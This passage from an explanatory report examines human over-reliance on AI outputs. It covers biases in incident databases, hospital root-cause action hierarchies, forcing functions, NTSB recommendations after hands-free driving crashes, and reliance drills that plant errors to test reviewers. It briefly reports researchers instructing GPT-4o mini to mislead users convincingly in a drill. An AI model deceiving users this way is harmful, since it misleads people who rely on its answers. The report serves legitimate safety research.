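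Journalists write after the harm is known, so hindsight affects the reports that get published. The instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models also covered users who failed to question outputs "that turned out to be wrong". Someone who checks outputs carefully but misses one harmful error might therefore appear in the database, while someone who accepts 1,000 correct outputs without checking them never will.

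The database accepts near misses, but journalists seldom report errors that somebody caught. Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 serious errors in a year, staff catch 950 of them, and journalists report 5 of the other 50. The database gains five entries, all with a failed check, although staff caught 95 per cent of the errors. If people use the tool twice as much the next year, with the same error rate and equally careful staff, the database will probably gain about ten entries, and the staff may appear to have become less careful.

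A database therefore cannot provide the miss rate an investigator needs to judge a checker. To find out how often over-reliance occurs per use, researchers would also need to know how many outputs people received. Mengesha and colleagues found that such usage data are unavailable for most kinds of AI harm.

### Counts that rise while the risk falls

Mengesha and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a case for which they could estimate use. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when users in the United States sought support. They compared entries in the OECD's incident monitor with estimates based on chatbot use and data from OpenAI:

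| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases, without duplicates and general reports | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Share of those conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.6 times |

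The number of entries rose almost tenfold while the estimated risk per conversation fell by nearly half. Total harmful responses still increased because many more people used chatbots. Someone who looked only at the entries would have been right that the harm was growing, but would have greatly overestimated how fast and wrongly concluded that each conversation had become more dangerous.

These estimates are uncertain because the researchers had to assume that OpenAI's figures applied to other companies' chatbots. They gave a 59 per cent probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 per cent probability that harm per conversation was rising. In the remaining 32 per cent, the direction was unclear.

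One entry can also represent one event or thousands. In the AI Incident Database, the researchers' tool found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of these conversations came from two general reports, one of them about OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. Entries on over-reliance could vary in the same way if one described a single lawyer's invented citations and another summarised hundreds of court cases.

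### Which claims survive

Over-reliance appears in a substantial number of recorded incidents. If the researcher's confirmation rate applies to all 147 labelled entries, a person would agree that about 100 of them describe over-reliance. The actual number of such events is almost certainly higher, since the press misses many and the models probably missed some of those it reported.

Over-reliance is recorded in 11 per cent of database entries, but labelling errors alone could move that share to 14 per cent or to 33. The label also describes a feature of the event without establishing that it caused the harm, so the evidence does not support the claim that over-reliance causes 11 per cent of AI incidents.

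Ibrahim and colleagues found that the yearly number of over-reliance entries rose between 2015 and 2025, while their share of all entries persisted. They consider their labels good enough to describe trends, but recommend more human coders and a larger sample before anyone compares categories or tests for a change at a particular date. AI use and press attention also grew over this period, so the increase does not show that people are checking AI outputs less carefully.

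Mengesha and colleagues point out that incomplete data can still support comparisons over time if the bias stays the same. If the press reports 1 per cent of cases in each of two years, twice as many reports means twice as many cases. For over-reliance, the bias has probably changed. Since *Mata v. Avianca*, courts and journalists have been looking for invented citations, so a mistake that nobody would have noticed in 2022 can now lead to a published ruling and a news story.

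The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of entries attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, but the share of intentional incidents also rose. Its *AI Incident Tracker*, which summarises an earlier version of the data, attributes 57 per cent of incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35 per cent across all years. The rise in human causes therefore probably reflects fraud and deepfakes more than careless checking.

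The growth in fraud can also lower the share of entries that involve over-reliance, even if the number of such entries stays the same. If 20 of 100 entries in one year involve over-reliance, and the next year has a similar 100 entries plus 100 deepfake scams, the share falls from 20 to 10 per cent even though people have not become better at checking automated outputs.

An investigator can still use a database to find similar incidents and the original reports about them. A hospital investigating a false entry by an AI scribe could search for other scribe errors and ask the hospitals involved who was required to review the notes. It should not use 11 or 23 per cent as the probability that its own doctor over-relied on the scribe, because most entries in the database involve neither a scribe nor a doctor.

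## Choosing corrective actions that fit the cause

Organisations usually fix the cause that their investigators name, and investigators could describe the 40-second approval in the invented outage in at least two ways. If they write that "the approver over-relied on the assistant", the company will probably remind approvers to be careful and send this approver on a course. If they write that he could not look up the live server within his two-minute target, the company has to change the screen, the target or the servers.

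*RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide for hospital investigators from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, does not accept "human error" as a root cause. It argues that when a well-meaning, well-trained person makes an error in their usual workplace, something in that workplace made the error easier, and the next person will face the same conditions. Retraining the first person does not change those conditions, and the effect of training everyone fades as staff leave. The same reasoning applies to over-reliance on automated outputs. The guide excludes criminal acts, deliberately unsafe acts and staff misuse of alcohol or drugs, which a separate process should handle.

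### The action hierarchy

The guide ranks corrective actions as stronger, intermediate or weaker. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed this "action hierarchy" in 2001, modelling it on a scheme for protecting workers from hazards. Stronger actions depend less on people remembering to do something correctly. The hierarchy does not mention AI, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

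| Strength | Healthcare examples | Comparable remedies for the invented outage |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that only fit the correct connector | The servers refuse to shut down a live database |
| Intermediate | Two nurses calculate a dose independently; more staff; software changes; practice in a simulator | The approver identifies the live server before seeing the recommendation; more approvers; a screen that shows the date of each source; practice with the assistant's typical errors |
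| Weaker | One nurse reviews another's calculation; warnings; new policies; training | A second approver reads the same explanation; a notice that AI can make mistakes; a rule to check the inventory; a talk about over-reliance |

The guide calls for at least one stronger or intermediate action from every review. IHI's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) is stricter and calls for one for each identified cause. In one of its examples, a patient slides off a chair in the shower. The weaker action is to retrain the nurses, the intermediate one is to have extra staff help patients at risk of falling, and the stronger one is to use a chair with secure straps. Weaker actions are still useful, since staff need to know how the new chair works, but they are unlikely to be enough alone.

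The hierarchy ranks types of action, but a strong type can still be the wrong choice. Standardising equipment counts as a stronger action, but a hospital that standardises on one AI tool also spreads that tool's errors to every ward. Blocking the shutdown of live databases would not help if the assistant's next mistake were deleting a backup. An investigator therefore has to check that the action would have interrupted the events that led to this harm, and then consider which similar events it would still allow.

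### Limiting what the system can do

A permission limit that works as designed needs little experimental support, because it stops an agent from deleting a live system even if someone carelessly approves the agent's plan. If the block in the outage example failed once in every 100 dangerous commands, it would still prevent 99 per cent of these outages.

Permission limits are hard to keep in place. Engineers sometimes need to shut down a live database, so someone must be able to override the block, and people who use an override every day soon click through it without checking. Amazon attributed its December outage to a role that had broader permissions than expected. A company that relies on permission limits should test them by attempting the forbidden action in a copy of the system.

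### Making people think before they accept

A "cognitive forcing function" is a design that makes people think before they can continue, for example by asking for their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot design, summarises this research and reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But the effect depends on the setting. In an experiment with 373 participants who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The interventions did worst among people who don't much enjoy effortful thought.

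Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts that appear after the AI's output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants were assigned to one of four groups:

- One group had to identify the hidden assumptions behind steps in the plan.
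- Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed.
- A third did both exercises.
- The control group did neither.

People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty outputs than people who considered changes to the plan (Cramér's V = 0.19, a small effect). With groups of this size, that is a difference of at most about 19 percentage points. No other difference in over-reliance was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, including the one between the assumptions and control groups. The main comparison therefore does not establish that the assumptions prompt is better than a screen with no prompt, although a manager could expect that from the statement in the paper's abstract that the prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance".

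A second analysis in the paper adds to the doubt because it contradicts the raw results. It reports that the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45), but the group given that prompt was the most accurate in the raw results. It also reports higher accuracy on tasks with errors, where the raw results show lower accuracy. The analysis may have coded accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round. Until someone resolves this, the experiment only weakly supports introducing the prompt.

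Staff opinion is a poor substitute for such tests. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people often found the most effective interventions frustrating.

### Showing sources, reasons and uncertainty

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. In the outage, a fuller explanation from the assistant would probably have helped little, because the approver would still have needed five minutes to look up the live server. Displaying the server's status beside the command would cut that check to seconds.

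Leaving part of a solution for people to work out does not necessarily help either. In another study the paper cites, partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more, possibly because they gave people more to check.

The 2026 trial described earlier gives some support for telling staff how reliable a system is, since accuracy ratings improved physicians' diagnostic scores. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend training models to express uncertainty, which current models cannot do reliably. A 95 per cent confidence figure attached to a wrong answer could make over-reliance worse, so an organisation should compare confidence figures with actual error rates before showing them to staff.

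### Adding a second reviewer

The action hierarchy rates having two nurses each calculate a dose as an intermediate safeguard, and having one nurse look over another's calculation as a weaker one. A second approver who reads the assistant's explanation is likewise reviewing existing work, and may accept the error for the same reason as the first approver.

The hypothetical outage rate of one in 4,000 requests assumed that the engineer and the approver each independently miss half of the dangerous commands. Adding a third person who also independently misses half would reduce the rate to one in 8,000. But if all three believe the same confident sentence and miss the same commands, the rate is one in 2,000 with or without the third person.

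A new reviewer can also make the existing one less careful. Suppose the existing reviewer used to miss 50 per cent of errors, but now misses 80 per cent because he expects the new reviewer to catch them. If the new reviewer misses 60 per cent of what remains, together they miss 48 per cent, which is barely better than the existing reviewer did alone.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer who signed a ChatGPT-assisted filing relied on the colleague who prepared it, and the colleague had relied on the chatbot. Amazon made peer review mandatory after its December outage, but this will probably help with AI errors only if the reviewer has a separate source of information and time to use it.

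### Training and warnings

Telling people about a bias costs little, but it is often one of the least effective remedies. It did not help in the road-hazard experiment described earlier. Training and a poster also failed to prevent the second wrong lens implant.

Practice with real failures looks more promising. In the life-support simulation, volunteers who had seen the automated aid fail during training checked more of the relevant readings afterwards. This fits the hierarchy, which ranks simulator practice with refresher sessions above ordinary training. A useful exercise for the approvers would include commands based on outdated pages and access to the inventory needed to catch them.

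### The NTSB's recommendations after the Ford crashes

Ford tried to prevent misunderstandings before it launched BlueCruise. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that in an early trial using General Motors' Super Cruise as a benchmark, 80 per cent of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged. A quarter assumed the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, Ford refined the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts, and says it has found no signs of confusion since the launch.

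Clearer messages suit a driver who does not understand the system. The NTSB inferred that the San Antonio driver did understand it, and he looked away anyway. After the two crashes the NTSB made six new recommendations, none of which asks for driver training or a clearer manual:

| Recommendation | Finding it addresses |
|---|---|
| **H-26-1, Department of Transportation:** issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle | Manufacturers have no federal guidelines for combining partial automation with other safety systems |
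| **H-26-2, NHTSA:** require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes | Manufacturers learn of some crashes late or not at all |
| **H-26-3, NHTSA:** require those cars to record data about the automation | No federal rule requires these data |
| **H-26-4, NHTSA:** require driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances away and distinguishes a phone from the road | Monitoring failed in these and earlier crashes, and the US has no performance standard |
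| **H-26-5, Ford:** make the same improvements to monitoring in new cars | A brief glance at the road reset the alert timer, and the camera could not tell a phone from the road |
| **H-26-6, Ford:** keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise in new cars, and set suitable limits on speeding | Drivers could switch the braking off and set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the limit |

The NTSB also repeated an earlier request that NHTSA require all new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Such a requirement would address the Philadelphia driver's drinking whether or not she was using automation.

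H-26-6 is the clearest example of a stronger action, because it removes a choice from the driver. It would probably have done little in San Antonio, where the NTSB thought the situation was beyond what the emergency braking could handle. Limiting hands-free driving to speeds the car can handle might have done more. This is one of the NTSB's strongest measures, but it appears in H-26-1, where the NTSB asks only for guidelines, which manufacturers could ignore.

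The monitoring recommendations are harder to classify because a driver-monitoring system uses both audible alarms, which rank as weaker in the hierarchy, and computer alerts, which rank as intermediate. Ford's system waited five seconds before its first alert, while Euro NCAP requires one after three seconds. A three-second limit alone would not have produced an alert in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, because the driver's longest look at the screen in that time lasted 1.6 seconds. Counting accumulated glances could have produced one, but he had already received two alerts in the previous half-minute, so a third might not have changed his behaviour. Switching off hands-free driving after repeated glances away would be closer to a forcing function, provided the car did it safely.

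These cars already had the kind of remedy that earlier crashes seemed to call for. After Williston, the NTSB criticised manufacturers for judging attention by a hand on the steering wheel. Ford added a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, which the NTSB considers an improvement, but the camera counted a 0.2-second glance as attention. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, so better monitoring is technically feasible. However, each version needs testing against the ways drivers look away.

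H-26-2 and H-26-3 would help investigators find causes and regulators see whether the other changes worked, but they would not stop a driver from looking at a screen. Both recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so cars already on the road would not change.

Ford told CNN that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is compatible with the NTSB's findings, which mostly concern the design. The NTSB's 90-day deadline for replies fell in mid-July 2026, but no detailed public reply from Ford or the two agencies appears to be available.

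### Using planted errors to test a remedy

IHI's guide requires at least one measure for every corrective action. A process measure shows whether the organisation carried out the action, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked. In a hand-hygiene campaign, for example, the process measure might be whether staff clean their hands in 95 per cent of 100 observed encounters with patients, and the outcome measure might be whether infections fall by 20 per cent. One named person should be responsible for each action, because a committee dilutes responsibility.

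Harmful AI errors may be too rare to serve as an outcome measure. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes deliberately making an AI system's output worse to see whether people still follow it. In such a reliance drill, the organisation decides what errors to plant, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for any harm it caused and corrects the over-reliance it finds.

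In the main example, doctors use an AI assistant to draft emails to patients. About one email in 1,000 contains a small but important medical mistake. The software prevents doctors from sending anything during a drill, but they can suspend the drill if an email is urgent. In settings such as nuclear command, where misleading someone is always too dangerous, drills belong in a separate training environment.

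An organisation can plant errors by hand or instruct the model to produce them. When Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to mislead the user convincingly, it wrongly answered a question about heart sounds that it usually got right. A model told to deceive may produce errors that are easier or harder to spot than its ordinary ones, so after an incident it is safer to plant variations on the error that caused the harm.

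Their definition of over-reliance requires that the person would have done better alone, so missing a planted error does not prove it. The organisation also needs to know how people perform without the AI. Their proposed response starts at the weak end of the hierarchy, with a warning and then a safety course, and reserves redesign for cases where many people fail. If the investigation has already found that the check could not work, the organisation should redesign it first and use the drill to test the new version.

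### What 40 planted errors can show

Suppose the company adds the live server's name to the approval screen, then plants 40 harmful commands and intercepts any that get through. Approvers catch 30, or 75 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 86 per cent, which rules out a nearly perfect check but is too wide to give a precise catch rate. The interval assumes that the 40 results are independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater if four approvers each received ten of the commands.

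If approvers caught 28 of 40 planted errors in a drill before the change, the catch rate has risen from 70 to 75 per cent. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points worse to 25 points better. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, the company would need about 1,250 planted errors in each drill. Forty would probably be enough to detect a rise from 70 to 95 per cent, which is the kind of improvement a good redesign should aim for.

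Planting more errors would make the result more precise but require more requests. At one error per 1,000 requests, 40 errors require 40,000 requests, and 1,250 errors require 1.25 million. The company could finish sooner by planting an error in every tenth request, but people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the result would be less representative of everyday work.

Records of checking behaviour provide more data. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people verify outputs, for example by opening the sources. If the company extended the two-minute target, it could count how often approvers opened the inventory before approving, and every ordinary request would add to the sample. A rise from 2 to 60 per cent would be clear after a few hundred requests. It would show that approvers now open the inventory, but the company would still need planted errors to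 find out whether they notice what is in it.

### When people know about the drill

An announced drill tends to overestimate the everyday catch rate because people know they are being tested. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager choose the time secretly, but after the first drill, everyone knows that another may come. If the catch rate is higher in the second drill, the new screen may have helped, or approvers may suspect that any odd command is a test.

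The company can separate these explanations by giving the new screen to a randomly chosen half of the approvers and drilling both groups at the same time. Expecting a drill should then affect both groups similarly, so any difference in their results should come from the screen.

Drills might also reduce over-reliance by themselves. Hunter and colleagues proposed, but did not run, a trial to test this with at least 150 medical students. One group would answer questions without AI, another with AI, and a third with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback on whether they had caught them. An optional fourth group would see the planted errors without feedback, which would show whether any improvement depends on the feedback.

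People can catch more errors but also start rejecting good advice, which the catch rate does not show. In the invented company, approvers who refused every command would catch all 40 planted errors but leave every fault unrepaired. The drill should also record how many correct commands approvers reject and how long repairs take. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can cause anxiety or drive people to AI tools that the organisation does not monitor, and recommend a debriefing after each drill.

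A remedy can also wear off. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American association of healthcare risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final analysis meeting and audits to confirm that staff keep to the changes for 12 to 18 months. The supplier may well update the AI model during that time. If the new version makes different errors, the company needs to repeat the drill with those errors, because approvers who have learned to spot an outdated page may miss a command that targets the wrong server for another reason.
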